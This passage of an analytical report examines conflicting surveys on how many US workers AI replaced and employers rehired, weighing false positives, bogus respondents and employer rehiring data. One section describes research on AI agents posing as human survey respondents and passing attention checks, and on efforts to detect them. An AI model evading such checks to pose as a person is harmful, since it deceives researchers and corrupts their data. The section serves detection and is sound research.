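The factor of six assumes that employers asked back everyone they replaced. If they asked back half, SHL's result would imply that AI had replaced 38% of workers, or about 13 times Dixon's share. If they asked back 30%, the proportion that Gartner expects employers to rehire by 2029, AI would have replaced 64% of workers.

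Chance can't account for this. The two percentages are 16.1 points apart, and the standard error of that difference is √(1.22² + 0.48²), or 1.3 points, so the gap is about 12 standard errors. Even if all of Dixon's unsure respondents had lost a job to AI, Dixon's share would rise only to about 7%, still well under half of SHL's.

Dixon gives several reasons to be cautious about the 3%. Workers have difficulty knowing whether they lost a job because of AI. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, although YouGov matched the sample to the employed population on age, gender, race, education and other characteristics. All of them had jobs. The survey also captures only one moment, when, Dixon notes, the workforce was shrinking and employers were reportedly citing AI as a leading reason for layoffs.

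Most of these cautions apply to SHL's survey too. A shared weakness can make both results wrong, but it can't easily explain why one is six times the other.

If Dixon's 3% is too low, the most likely reason is that it leaves out unemployed people. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports that 41% of unemployed respondents in an Ipsos survey for the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy group, said AI had already had a negative effect on their field. Far fewer must have lost their own jobs to AI, but if all of them had, that would be 41% of 7.07 million unemployed people, or 2.9 million. Adding these to Dixon's 4.9 million gives 7.8 million, or 4.6% of everyone working or looking for work, which is still far below 19.1%.

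### What other surveys measure

Most other recent surveys ask workers what they fear or how they use AI, so they can only show whether SHL's figure is plausible.

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that US workers saw, on average, a 20% chance of losing their jobs to generative AI within two years. In SHL's survey, just as high a percentage of respondents said this had already happened to them and that their employer had then regretted it. The 20% is an average of workers' guesses, which a few very worried workers can raise considerably, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of workers expect to lose their jobs. Compared with Dixon's result of 3% over more than three years, it suggests that workers fear much more job loss to AI than has happened so far.

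The Ipsos survey for Groundwork asked workers whether they expected AI to replace their job, rather than how probable they thought it was, and got lower numbers. NationofChange reports that 12% of Black workers and 4% of white workers expected to be replaced. Both shares are below the 19.1% of workers whom AI has already replaced at least once, according to SHL's figures. It would be strange for so many replaced workers to feel safe again, though some who were asked back might conclude that the danger had passed.

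Figures on the use of AI at work set looser limits on how many workers it could have replaced. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, cites a two-year study by Gallup, Jobs for the Future and The Families & Workers Fund in which 28% of US employees used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work at all. Hartley and colleagues put adoption among US workers in the mid-to-high 30% range at the end of 2025. It seems unlikely that AI took over the jobs of at least 19% of workers when fewer than half had ever used it at work, though it is possible, because a chatbot that answers customers can replace call-centre staff whether or not their remaining colleagues use AI. Employers' accounts also cast doubt on the 19% figure. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, only 14% of respondents reported workforce reductions due to AI.

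Dixon also notes that the 3% agrees with research from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre that tracks AI's effect on the US labour market and has found no widespread effect so far. If a company dismisses an accountant in March and rehires them in May, its headcount and mix of occupations are the same in June as in February. Statistics for the whole economy might therefore not show a modest amount of AI rebounding, though they would almost certainly show 31 million cases.

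### What could bring the figures closer together

The surveys may have measured different things. Dixon asked about a lost job, whereas SHL, according to the news coverage, asked whether AI had replaced the respondent. A translator who moved to another team while software did the translating, then got the work back, could truthfully answer yes to SHL and no to Dixon.

Freelance job losses are also hard to classify. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), which reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, describes Jennifer Schalhoub, a freelance writer in New Jersey. She had recently lost a job writing letters to government officials and suspected that AI had a role in the loss. A freelancer with several clients might not regard the end of one contract as losing a job, and official layoff figures would not include it.

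Some workers may also have had fewer shifts for a while. In October, 4.8 million Americans, or 3% of everyone employed, were working part time because their hours had been cut or they couldn't find full-time work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI can be responsible for at most a fraction of these cases. But the figure leaves out people who had already got their hours back, who might tell SHL that their employer had asked them to return.

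These broader meanings could close the gap with Dixon by themselves only if about 16% of American workers had gone through a reversal of this kind while keeping a job. Fewer than half have used AI at work, so more than a third of AI users would have had to lose tasks, shifts or clients to it and then get them back. A broader meaning would also conflict with SHL's own account of the result, because Beaumont describes businesses rehiring experts "they just let go of", and the translator was never let go.

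SHL's result fits the official figures much better if some respondents took the question to cover any layoff, as they could have if it contained the words "laid off", which SmarterArticles' paraphrase suggests. In that case 31 million is plausible, because US employers lay off or discharge more than 20 million people a year, and a fifth of workers could easily have been laid off and recalled at some point in their careers. Dixon's question is less open to this misreading because "due to AI" applies directly to the lost job. If respondents did misread SHL's question, the 19.1% could be a fair measure of the share of workers who have ever been laid off and recalled, with AI involved in only a small part of the cases.

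## How an online survey can overcount a rare experience

A *false positive* is a respondent who reports an experience they did not have, such as a hotel worker who counts an ordinary seasonal layoff as AI rebounding. Every survey has some. They inflate the estimate most when the experience is rare, because almost everyone in the sample could wrongly say yes, and too few people have had the experience for wrong "no" answers to offset those errors.

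Suppose that employers have replaced 30 of 1,000 workers with AI and asked them back, and that one person in ten answers wrongly. Three of those 30 workers say no, and 97 of the other 970 say yes. The survey finds 124 cases, or 12.4%, about four times the true share. If 500 of the 1,000 had had the experience, the same error rate would lead 50 people to wrongly say no and 50 to wrongly say yes, so the survey would still find 500 cases.

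### The error rate behind a result of 19.1%

The general formula is

observed share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

where *p* is the true share, *s* is the share of real cases who say yes, and *f* is the share of everyone else who wrongly say yes. If every real case says yes (*s* = 1), a true share of 3% supplies 3 points of SHL's 19.1%. The other 16.1 points must come from the remaining 97% of respondents, so *f* is 0.161 / 0.97, or 16.6%. The table repeats the calculation for other true shares and applies each to the 197 Americans who said yes.

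| True share | *f* needed to produce 19.1% | Real cases among the 197 | False positives among the 197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.3% | 10 | 187 |
| 3% | 16.6% | 31 | 166 |
| 5% | 14.8% | 51 | 146 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 103 | 94 |
| 15% | 4.8% | 154 | 43 |

For SHL's result to fit a true share of around 3%, about one in six people without the experience must have said that they had it. People who had the experience but said no make little difference to this estimate. With a true share of 3%, *f*, the rate of false yeses among people without the experience, would have to be 16.6% if everyone who had it said yes, and 18.1% if only half of them did.

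### Clicking for rewards

Much of the evidence on such errors comes from Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation that recruits its own respondents at random and has tested opt-in panels for years. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, describes its latest test, an online survey of 11,114 US adults in November 2024. The questionnaire included four trap questions, to which the true answer is almost certainly no:

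- 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station.
- 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920.
- 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker. The US has only ever built two.
- 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up.

Altogether, 18% made at least one of these claims. Pew calls such people bogus respondents, meaning people who don't try to answer truthfully and want to finish quickly and collect the reward. Some of them are organised. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found social networks where people swap tips on getting into paid surveys, and concluded that many apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English.

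Bogus respondents tend to answer yes to any question. In Mercer's survey, 7% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. An earlier Pew study found 8% on a similar measure in opt-in samples, but 1% to 2% in panels recruited at random. Hurried respondents also pick answers near the top of a list. Across 13 questions, listing an answer first instead of last raised its share by 7 points on average, and by 11 points among adults under 30. If SHL's questionnaire always listed "yes" first, both habits would have pushed the result up.

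Some people give false answers so that they can qualify for a reward. Many surveys begin by asking whether people belong to the group the client wants to hear from, and end without a reward for those who don't. Regular survey-takers learn that answering "yes" lets them continue. Mercer put the questions about Fizzypress and the railroad agency near the start so that they would look like this kind of screening. A question about being replaced by AI could look like screening too, particularly if it came before follow-up questions.

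Young adults stand out in Pew's tests. In 2022, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024). The figure was 24% among respondents who identified as Hispanic and 2% among everyone else. Bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers have too few people from these groups and pay for their answers, so Mercer doesn't conclude that real young or Hispanic people answer badly. The 24% of 18-to-24-year-olds who reported AI rebounding would fit this pattern.

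### Whether error rates reach 17%

The highest rate of false claims on any one of Mercer's four trap questions was 10%, for having been in space, which is well short of 17%. The 18% figure counts everyone who made at least one false claim across all four questions, whereas SHL's result depends on a single question. If *f* was 10% in SHL's survey, the true share would be 10.1%, and about 104 of the 197 Americans would be real cases. Bogus respondents at that rate could therefore explain about half of SHL's result.

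Higher rates have occurred within particular groups. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of US adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". The next month, Pew Research Center used the same statement and format with a randomly recruited panel of 5,140 adults, and 3% of those under 30 agreed. If 3% is right, *f* was 17.5% in the first poll, slightly more than would be needed to explain SHL's result. But that figure is for young adults, among whom bogus respondents are concentrated, and agree/disagree questions encourage people to agree.

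SHL may have raised the share of bogus respondents by surveying only employed people. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who open a survey say yes to everything, including whether they have a job, and that 54 of the other 90 truthfully say they have one. The 10 would then make up 15.6% of the 64 people who pass the screening, which is close to the 16.6% in the table. Propeller Insights may have confirmed employment in some other way, or removed most of these respondents, so the example only shows that an ordinary screening question can raise their share from 10% to about 16%.

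### One question about two events

Honest, attentive people can be false positives too. As Hong and SmarterArticles paraphrase it, SHL's question combined two events, being replaced by AI and later being asked to return. Someone who has experienced only one of them may still say yes, such as a copywriter who lost a job to AI and never heard from the employer again, or a hotel worker called back after a slow season.

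Pew's trap questions can't measure honest misreading, because careful readers know whether they have been to the space station. But Pew notes that people tend to give a positive answer when a question confuses them. If bogus respondents accounted for 10 points of the 16.6% error rate, honest misreading would have to account for the other 6.6 points, or about one respondent in 15. That seems possible for an awkward question, but nobody has published a test of this one.

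### AI programs that take surveys

Since 2025, researchers have also worried about survey respondents who aren't people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI program that completed questionnaires while posing as a person of a given age, income and education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which pollsters use to catch careless respondents. Pew Research Center, in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* (2026), calculates that someone with five automated accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, could make $30,000 a month.

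The number of such programs taking part in commercial surveys is disputed. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI programs and on 211 people questioned in person. They kept the five that best distinguished the programs from the people, then ran them on seven online platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each. The share who failed at least one test was 6% on Prolific, 11.8% on Cint Theorem, 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among the people questioned in person.

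A study funded by Prolific, which sells access to survey respondents, found far less. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The flagged answers were also poor, so Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific employee, thinks they more likely came from old-fashioned scripts than from chatbots. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool. The two studies also used different methods. Gordon's used participants with good records, while Zhang and colleagues' tests could flag a human who pasted in text or looked up an answer.

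Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the alarm mixes up three situations: a person getting AI help with an answer, a program completing a survey after a person gives it the link, and a program operating in a panel for months with no human involved. They write that Westwood demonstrated the second but not the third, which would require a believable account history and have to pass the panel's identity checks. Gordon co-wrote the reply, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected it.

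The distinction is useful for judging SHL's survey because AI help mostly affects written answers. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Someone who does that can still honestly answer a yes-or-no question about losing a job.

It is also unclear whether fully automated respondents would raise or lower the 19.1%. A program that imitates a typical worker would usually answer no when asked about a rare experience. If a tenth of a sample were such programs, a true share of 3% would come out as 2.7%. A program told to qualify for as many surveys as possible, or a crude script that clicks the first answer, would raise the result.

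Zhang and colleagues found that suspect responses can distort a result. They asked respondents to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Removing those who failed lowered the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the average among people questioned in person. But a panel's 19.6% failure rate can't be used as *f*, because *f* counts only respondents who wrongly say yes to a particular question.

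### What happens to the follow-up answers

False positives carry over into any question that depends on the first answer. If the true share were 3%, only about 31 of the 197 Americans would be real cases. The other 166, or 84%, would have given terms for accepting an invitation they never received.

SHL reported that 51% of the people asked back, in both countries together, wanted a substantial raise. Applied to the Americans, that is about 100 people. They could include all 31 real cases and 69 false positives, or no real cases and 100 false positives. The published percentage would be 51% either way, so readers could learn almost nothing from it about workers whom an employer had really asked back. The order of the options could matter too, because hurried respondents would have favoured a raise, the most popular condition, if it came first in the list.

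### An opt-in panel also found 3%

Dixon's survey is strong evidence against blaming the panel alone for SHL's figure. YouGov's respondents had also signed up to take surveys, as Dixon acknowledged in Fortune, yet only 3% said they had lost a job to AI. Even if all of them were wrong, *f* was at most about 3% in that survey. If *f* were the same in SHL's survey, the true share would still be 16.6%. For the true share to be 3%, *f* would have to be more than five times the highest value possible in Dixon's survey.

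YouGov's panel can produce false positives. The Holocaust poll that Pew checked was a YouGov poll for The Economist, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked*. In March 2026, the Bible Society, a British charity, withdrew a report of a "quiet revival" in churchgoing after YouGov admitted that the data contained potentially fraudulent responses. The report was based on polls of 19,101 adults in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024, as Lamb reported for CNN. They had shown churchgoing among 18-to-24-year-olds rising from 4% to 16%, according to Fowle in Premier Christianity. *No revival in sight*, by the British social research institute NatCen, puts church attendance below its pre-pandemic level.

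A well-known panel can therefore produce a large error, but it doesn't always. Dixon's question described one event instead of two and let people answer "not sure". SHL's wording, Propeller Insights' fraud checks, or both may have been looser. Some of the gap may also come from real experiences that Dixon's question left out. Without SHL's questionnaire and data, false positives are only a possible explanation of the 19.1%.

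SHL's confidence in the data wouldn't show that the data are accurate. The Bible Society delayed its report for three months while its researchers questioned YouGov about weighting, sampling error and other problems. But as a client it could not see the systems that detect ineligible respondents and had to rely on YouGov's assurances. Those assurances proved wrong, according to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report*.

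### Checks that would reveal false positives

SHL or Propeller Insights could run the first five of these checks with data they may already have. The last three would need new questions.

1. Publish the exact question, its answer options and the questions just before it. This would show whether a person who had experienced only one of the two events could reasonably say yes.
2. Count how many of the 197 also said yes to nearly every other yes/no question. A high number would point to yes-saying.
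3. If the order of the answers varied, compare the people who saw "yes" first with those who saw it last. Attentive respondents would give about the same result in both groups.
4. Compare the answers with other details, such as how long each person has worked for the current employer. Someone with ten unbroken years in one job can't have lost that job to AI in 2024.
5. Recalculate the 19.1% without respondents who failed trap questions, if the survey had any. In Mercer's test, removing such people cut the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions from 7% to 1%. More common checks, such as looking for people who finish too fast, miss most bogus respondents. Matching names to voter records made matters worse, raising the share to 12%, mainly because many honest people had declined to give their names.
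6. Split the question into steps: whether the person lost a job, when, what reason the employer gave, and whether the same employer later asked him or her to return. An open-ended question about what the AI took over would help too, though a fluent answer no longer proves that a person wrote it. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that programs imitating a whole respondent pushed existing text detectors toward chance, but left traces in their behaviour across the survey.
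7. Go back to 20 of the 197, chosen at random, and ask for the employer's name, the dates and any message inviting them to return. If the true share were 3%, only about three of the 20 would be real cases. If the 19.1% were accurate, nearly all of them would be.
8. Put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, as Pew did with the Holocaust statement. With 1,000 workers, a true share of 3% would have a sampling error of about 1 point, so the result could hardly be mistaken for 19%.

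## How often employers reverse AI job cuts, and why

Employer surveys and payroll records offer another way to check SHL's finding, because employers know which jobs they cut and later refilled. Published figures for how often employers reverse AI layoffs range from about 5% to 68%, largely because some sources count companies while others count jobs or people.

### Companies, roles and people

Suppose ten companies each cut 100 jobs because of AI, and three of them later refill 20 jobs each. They offer 40 of these 60 jobs to former staff. Thirty accept, and outsiders take the other 30 jobs. All 60 are *reinstated roles*, meaning jobs that an employer cut and then filled again, with the former worker or someone else.

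| What is counted | Number | Out of | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that reinstated any role | 3 | 10 companies | 30% |
| Roles reinstated | 60 | 1,000 roles cut | 6% |
| Workers asked back | 40 | 1,000 workers who lost jobs | 4% |
| Workers who returned | 30 | 1,000 workers who lost jobs | 3% |

A headline saying that 30% of companies had reversed their AI layoffs would be true, even though 97% of the laid-off workers never went back. SHL's percentage is a share of all workers, so it would be 0.4% if these ten companies were the whole economy and employed 10,000 people.

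### What hiring managers and HR staff report

Robert Half's 32% is a percentage only of hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI. Hong dates the survey to July, but the television station WPXI reported the result alongside the job figures for May. The managers therefore probably answered in April, when Robert Half surveyed more than 2,000 hiring managers for *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring* (2026).

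Hong doesn't say how many managers worked at organisations that had cut jobs. If they were one in five of those surveyed, there would be about 400 of them, and the sampling error would be 4.6 points. The 32% would then be about 128 managers, or 6% of everyone surveyed.

Robert Half describes the group behind its figure in two ways. *Navigating the AI era* gives the figure as "3 in 10 who eliminated positions after implementing AI", while *The AI hiring paradox* gives it as 3 in 10 employers, which would mean almost five times as many reversals if only a fifth of organisations had cut jobs. Both refer to cuts made *after* adopting AI, whereas Hong writes *because of* AI. A company that bought AI software in 2024 and cut jobs when sales fell in 2025 fits Robert Half's description but not Hong's.

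Each manager's answer counts equally, whether the organisation cut three jobs or 3,000. The managers also reported on roles, not on who filled them. Dawn Fay, Robert Half's operational president, blurred that difference when she told WPXI that companies were "bringing employees back". Robert Half is a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire, and it publishes the 3 in 10 figure beside a finding that 67% are more likely to turn to a staffing firm for help with AI-related hiring problems.

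A Canadian edition of the survey produced a similar result. It questioned 1,365 hiring managers, and 34% of those who had eliminated positions after adopting AI had since added back the same or very similar roles, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. The agreement makes sampling error a less likely explanation, but the same company ran both surveys, so they would share any flaw in the question.

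Careerminds, which sells outplacement and workforce-planning services, found far more rehiring than Robert Half did. In February 2026 it surveyed 600 HR professionals whose organisations had laid people off in the previous 12 months. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 78.8% of them, about 473 people, said the layoffs were due to technological advances such as AI. Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) reports that 32.7% of companies with AI-led layoffs had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. Together, 68.3% had refilled at least a quarter, more than twice the share that had reinstated any role in Robert Half's survey.

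The base, meaning the number of responses used to calculate the percentages, may explain part of the gap. Careerminds reports that rehiring costs cancelled out the savings at 42.37% of organisations, while 26.69% still saved money. If every response counted equally, 236 and 472 are the only bases up to 600 that produce both percentages.

A base of 472 would include nearly everyone whose organisation had AI-led layoffs. Then either all of those organisations had rehired, or some people answered a question about rehiring costs that their organisation never had. A base of 236 would be half of that group, presumably the half whose organisations had rehired. If the 68.3% has the same smaller base, it represents about 161 people, or 34% of those whose organisations had AI-led layoffs. The Careerminds and Robert Half figures for organisations reinstating any role would then be much closer to each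 other, at 50% and 32%.

Careerminds' figures also give a rough estimate of the share of roles reinstated. If every organisation cut the same number of jobs, employers refilled 26% to 60% of them, depending on where each organisation fell within its range. With the smaller base, the estimate drops to 13% to 30%. Careerminds puts these results under a heading about rehiring "laid-off employees", but the questions as reported were about roles.

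### Regret and forecasts

Regret is weaker evidence of a reversal than rehiring, because an employer can regret a layoff without refilling the job. CPA Practice Advisor's headline figure of nine in ten HR leaders combines the 41.2% who would definitely handle AI-driven redundancies differently with the 50.3% who would make selective changes, such as cutting different roles. Those in the second group may be content with most of the cuts.

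TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* attributes another widely repeated figure, that 55% of employers regret AI layoffs, to the research firm Forrester. The figure may have come from Orgvue, which sells software for planning organisations. Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) reports that 39% of business leaders had made employees redundant because of deploying AI, and that 55% of those leaders admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. The percentages match, but ITPro treats the Forrester and Orgvue research as separate.

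Orgvue's title, like Fortune's headline on SHL, applies the percentage to the wrong group. The 55% covers only the 39% of surveyed business leaders who had made AI-related redundancies, so it amounts to 21% of all those surveyed. Some of that 21% may have thought they cut the wrong people rather than too many people.

Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecasts that employers will quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs, with the jobs returning "offshore or at lower wages". A company that lays off a customer service agent in Ohio and later hires one in Manila has restored the job without asking the Ohio agent to return.

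Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives, has published its 30% forecast at least three times, and the wording has become firmer:

- On 29 June, Gartner (2026) expected employers to rehire "up to 30%" of employees displaced by AI by 2029.
- On 9 September, Gartner (2026) predicted that 30% of employees laid off because AI replaced them "will need to be rehired" by then.
- On 28 October, it predicted that employers will rehire 30%. The release that Tilo links to adds a condition: if organisations don't overhaul their workforce planning.

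The June version would still be correct if employers rehired 5%. The September version is about a need, which employers may not meet. The October version would be hard to prove wrong, because Gartner could say that better planning kept rehiring low. Gartner's September release gives no method for the forecast, so the forecast is better treated as an informed guess than as evidence of what employers have done.

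In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed headcount reductions to AI would rehire staff for similar work under different job titles. The forecast is about the number of companies, not people, but the title of Tom's Guide's *Half of AI job cuts will be reversed by 2027* applies it to job cuts. If five of the ten companies in the earlier example rehired staff, they could reinstate anywhere from five jobs to 500.

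### What payroll records show

The best figure for how many laid-off workers return comes from Visier, which sells workforce analytics. It examined records covering 2.4 million employees at 142 large organisations worldwide and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees went back to the company that had let them go. According to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*, the data run from 2018 to 2024 and Visier looked for rehires within 15 months.

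Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* uses records of actual returns, which avoid the misreadings and careless answers that can distort a survey. On average, people came back after just under six months. The rehire rate was 120% higher for high performers than for other employees, and 68% higher for managers than for non-managers. Employees with 10 to 15 years of tenure also returned more often. Some laid-off workers are therefore much more likely to be asked back than the average suggests.

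The 5.3% rate covers layoffs for every reason, and most of the data predate the recent wave of cuts attributed to AI. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that the rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen, and that Visier's Andrea Derler found it hard to say why. The sample also isn't limited to the US. US employers that lay people off every slow season and then recall them probably have much higher rehire rates, but Visier's sample of large organisations may include few of them.

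Visier's rate also leaves out people who declined to return. In a Glassdoor poll of 6,000 professionals reported by Fortune (2023), 58% said they would never go back to a company that had laid them off. If 58% of the people asked back had refused, a return rate of 5.3% would mean employers asked back 12.6% of those they laid off. This estimate is rough because people may respond differently to a real offer than to a poll, and employers may first approach those most likely to accept.

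| Source | Data | Result | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | US hiring managers, probably April 2026 | 32% reinstated the same or similar roles | managers whose organisations cut jobs after adopting AI |
| Careerminds | HR professionals, February 2026 | 68% refilled at least a quarter of the roles | organisations with AI-led layoffs, or possibly only those that rehired |
| Orgvue | business leaders, published April 2025 | 55% admitted wrong decisions | leaders who made redundancies because of AI |
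| Forrester | forecast | half of layoffs reversed | AI-attributed layoffs |
| Gartner | forecast for 2029 | 30% rehired | employees replaced by AI |
| Visier | payroll records, 2018 to 2024 | 5.3% returned | employees laid off for any reason |

None of these rates can produce SHL's 19.1%, or 197 people, unless AI has replaced far more people than other evidence suggests. In a sample the size of SHL's, Dixon's 3% would be about 31 people. At Visier's rate, about two of the 31 would have returned, so employers would have asked back about four if 58% of those invited had refused. Gartner's 30% would give nine, and the top of the range for Careerminds, 60%, would give fewer than 20.

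### Ford, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Ford's 350 engineers are the best-known example of a reversal, but little suggests that AI took their jobs. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford hired them over three years and that they include former employees and people from its suppliers. TNW (2026) describes the group as rehired, newly hired or promoted. Neither source gives the number in each group. The promoted engineers had never left Ford, and those from suppliers may never have worked there.

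It is also unclear why the former employees left. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said that many of the most experienced engineers had retired or left before Ford had built their knowledge into its AI systems, according to Assembly Magazine. TNW notes that Ford has shed roughly 5,300 salaried positions since 2020 but found Poon vague about why these particular people had left. The Tom's Guide headline *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* therefore goes well beyond what Ford has said.

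Ford still uses AI, and the veterans now train junior staff and reprogram the AI tools. One system, which uses ordinary smartphones to check hoses and electrical connections, runs in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras. Poon says Ford mistakenly thought that AI given the company's design requirements would produce a high-quality product without the engineers' experience.

Klarna's workforce fell from 5,500 to 3,400 while the company promoted AI as a substitute for human work, according to Careerminds. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again in 2025, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs. Careerminds describes this as rehiring "those roles", but Klarna hired few people directly, and none of the reports identifies a former employee whom it asked back.

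Commonwealth Bank of Australia comes closest to what SHL describes. In July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. But staff reported the opposite, and the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime, and team leaders having to answer phones.

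The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank confirmed to Information Age that it had wrongly decided it no longer needed the jobs. It apologised to staff and let them choose between staying and voluntary redundancy, as Investing.com reported in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

The bank made this offer to the same people whose jobs it had planned to cut. Because they could stay in their current roles, the offer was closer to cancelling a layoff than to rehiring. Payroll records might show no departure or return for those who stayed, but those workers could reasonably tell SHL that AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back.

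All three cases involve older AI. Klarna's chatbot dates from early 2024, and Commonwealth Bank's bot was in use by July 2025. Ford began hiring veterans around 2023 to correct the shortcomings of systems that checked designs and parts. Newer AI is more capable, so these failures are a poor guide to how often a company replacing staff in late 2026 will need them back. But better AI would not prevent reversals caused by growing demand, and it could encourage employers to make deeper cuts.

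### Why employers change course

Beaumont attributes AI rebounding to companies automating jobs before they have assessed what the people in them can do. The reasons hiring managers gave Robert Half partly support this. Among US managers whose organisations had reinstated roles, 40% said the work required institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, 39% cited relationship management, and 38% said the positions needed more human oversight and quality control than expected.

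Two outside experts describe how an employer could miss such work. Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, told Bussewitz that companies overlook what employees do beyond their formal job descriptions, such as building trust within a team. Chhinzer told Canadian HR Reporter that job descriptions are often outdated lists of tasks, although about half of job performance depends on things like spotting problems and taking initiative. Managers also tend to inflate performance reviews, which makes it harder to see which employees the organisation needs to keep.

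But employers may know even less about AI than about their staff. In the Careerminds survey, 53.8% of HR leaders said that a clearer understanding of AI's capabilities would have led to better-informed decisions, while 40.6% wanted more data on employees' skills. SHL sells skills data, and Beaumont gives it the larger role. Chhinzer's first step, revising job descriptions, requires employers to look more closely at the work but not to test skills.

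Reversals can also happen when AI performs as planned. Increased business demand was a reason for 39% of the US managers, as many as cited relationship management. In Canada it tied for first place. Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* lists all eight reasons from the Canadian survey:

| Reason for reinstating roles | Share of managers |
|---|---|
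| AI needed more human oversight and quality control than expected | 38% |
| Business demand increased | 38% |
| The role involved relationships that AI couldn't manage | 37% |
| Teams didn't adopt the AI tools fully or consistently | 37% |
| The role required knowledge or context that AI lacked | 36% |
| Productivity gains were smaller than expected | 35% |
| Risk or compliance problems arose without a person in the role | 35% |
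| Remaining staff were burned out or overloaded | 33% |

The percentages add up to 289%, so managers chose almost three reasons each on average. Only five points separate the most and least chosen reasons, so the list can't identify a main cause. It also has no option for organisations that had no AI ready when they cut the jobs, or that cut them for another reason and blamed AI. The survey therefore couldn't measure how common either explanation was.

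Some evidence suggests that employers cut jobs before any AI could do the work. Chhinzer thinks such pre-emptive cuts are probably new, and partly blames technology vendors, who promised production increases of 20% to 30%. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at Forrester, told PropertyCasualty360 (2026) that when his firm asks whether a company has a mature, tested AI application ready to fill the jobs, "9 out of 10 times, the answer is no". Beaumont's statement that "the AI doesn't deliver" would be misleading at such companies, because they had not yet put any AI in place.

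Other employers may use AI as a pretext. Derler calls it a "very convenient explanation for layoffs", and Forrester believes some companies use it to excuse cuts caused by a weak economy. Kathy Ross, an analyst at Gartner, says broader economic conditions influenced most recent workforce reductions. In the Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, only 20% had reduced the number of agents because of AI. If a company cuts jobs because sales are falling and rehires when they recover, the reversal is not evidence of what AI can or cannot do.

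SHL's survey of workers can't settle which of these explanations is right, but a company's own records could:

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The employer overlooked part of the work | AI was in use before the cut. Errors, complaints or overtime then rose, although the amount of work stayed about the same. |
| The employer cut too early | The jobs ended before the AI was ready. |
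| Demand grew | AI did its planned share, but the total amount of work increased. |
| AI was a pretext | Sales or budgets fell before the cut, and there was no serious plan for AI to do those jobs. |

More than one explanation may apply. At Commonwealth Bank, call volumes rose, but the bank had also misjudged how many people it needed.

Caitlyn McDonough, an analyst at Gartner, argues that many organisations settle on the size of a layoff before working out what their work requires. Gartner recommends planning in five steps, which Tilo reports:

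1. Identify the workforce capabilities that matter most to the organisation's strategy.
2. Forecast how much work there will be and the capacity it will require.
3. Assess the future supply of workers and of AI that can do the work.
4. Measure the gaps, and compare solutions by cost, risk and speed.
5. Decide who sets priorities and pays for them.

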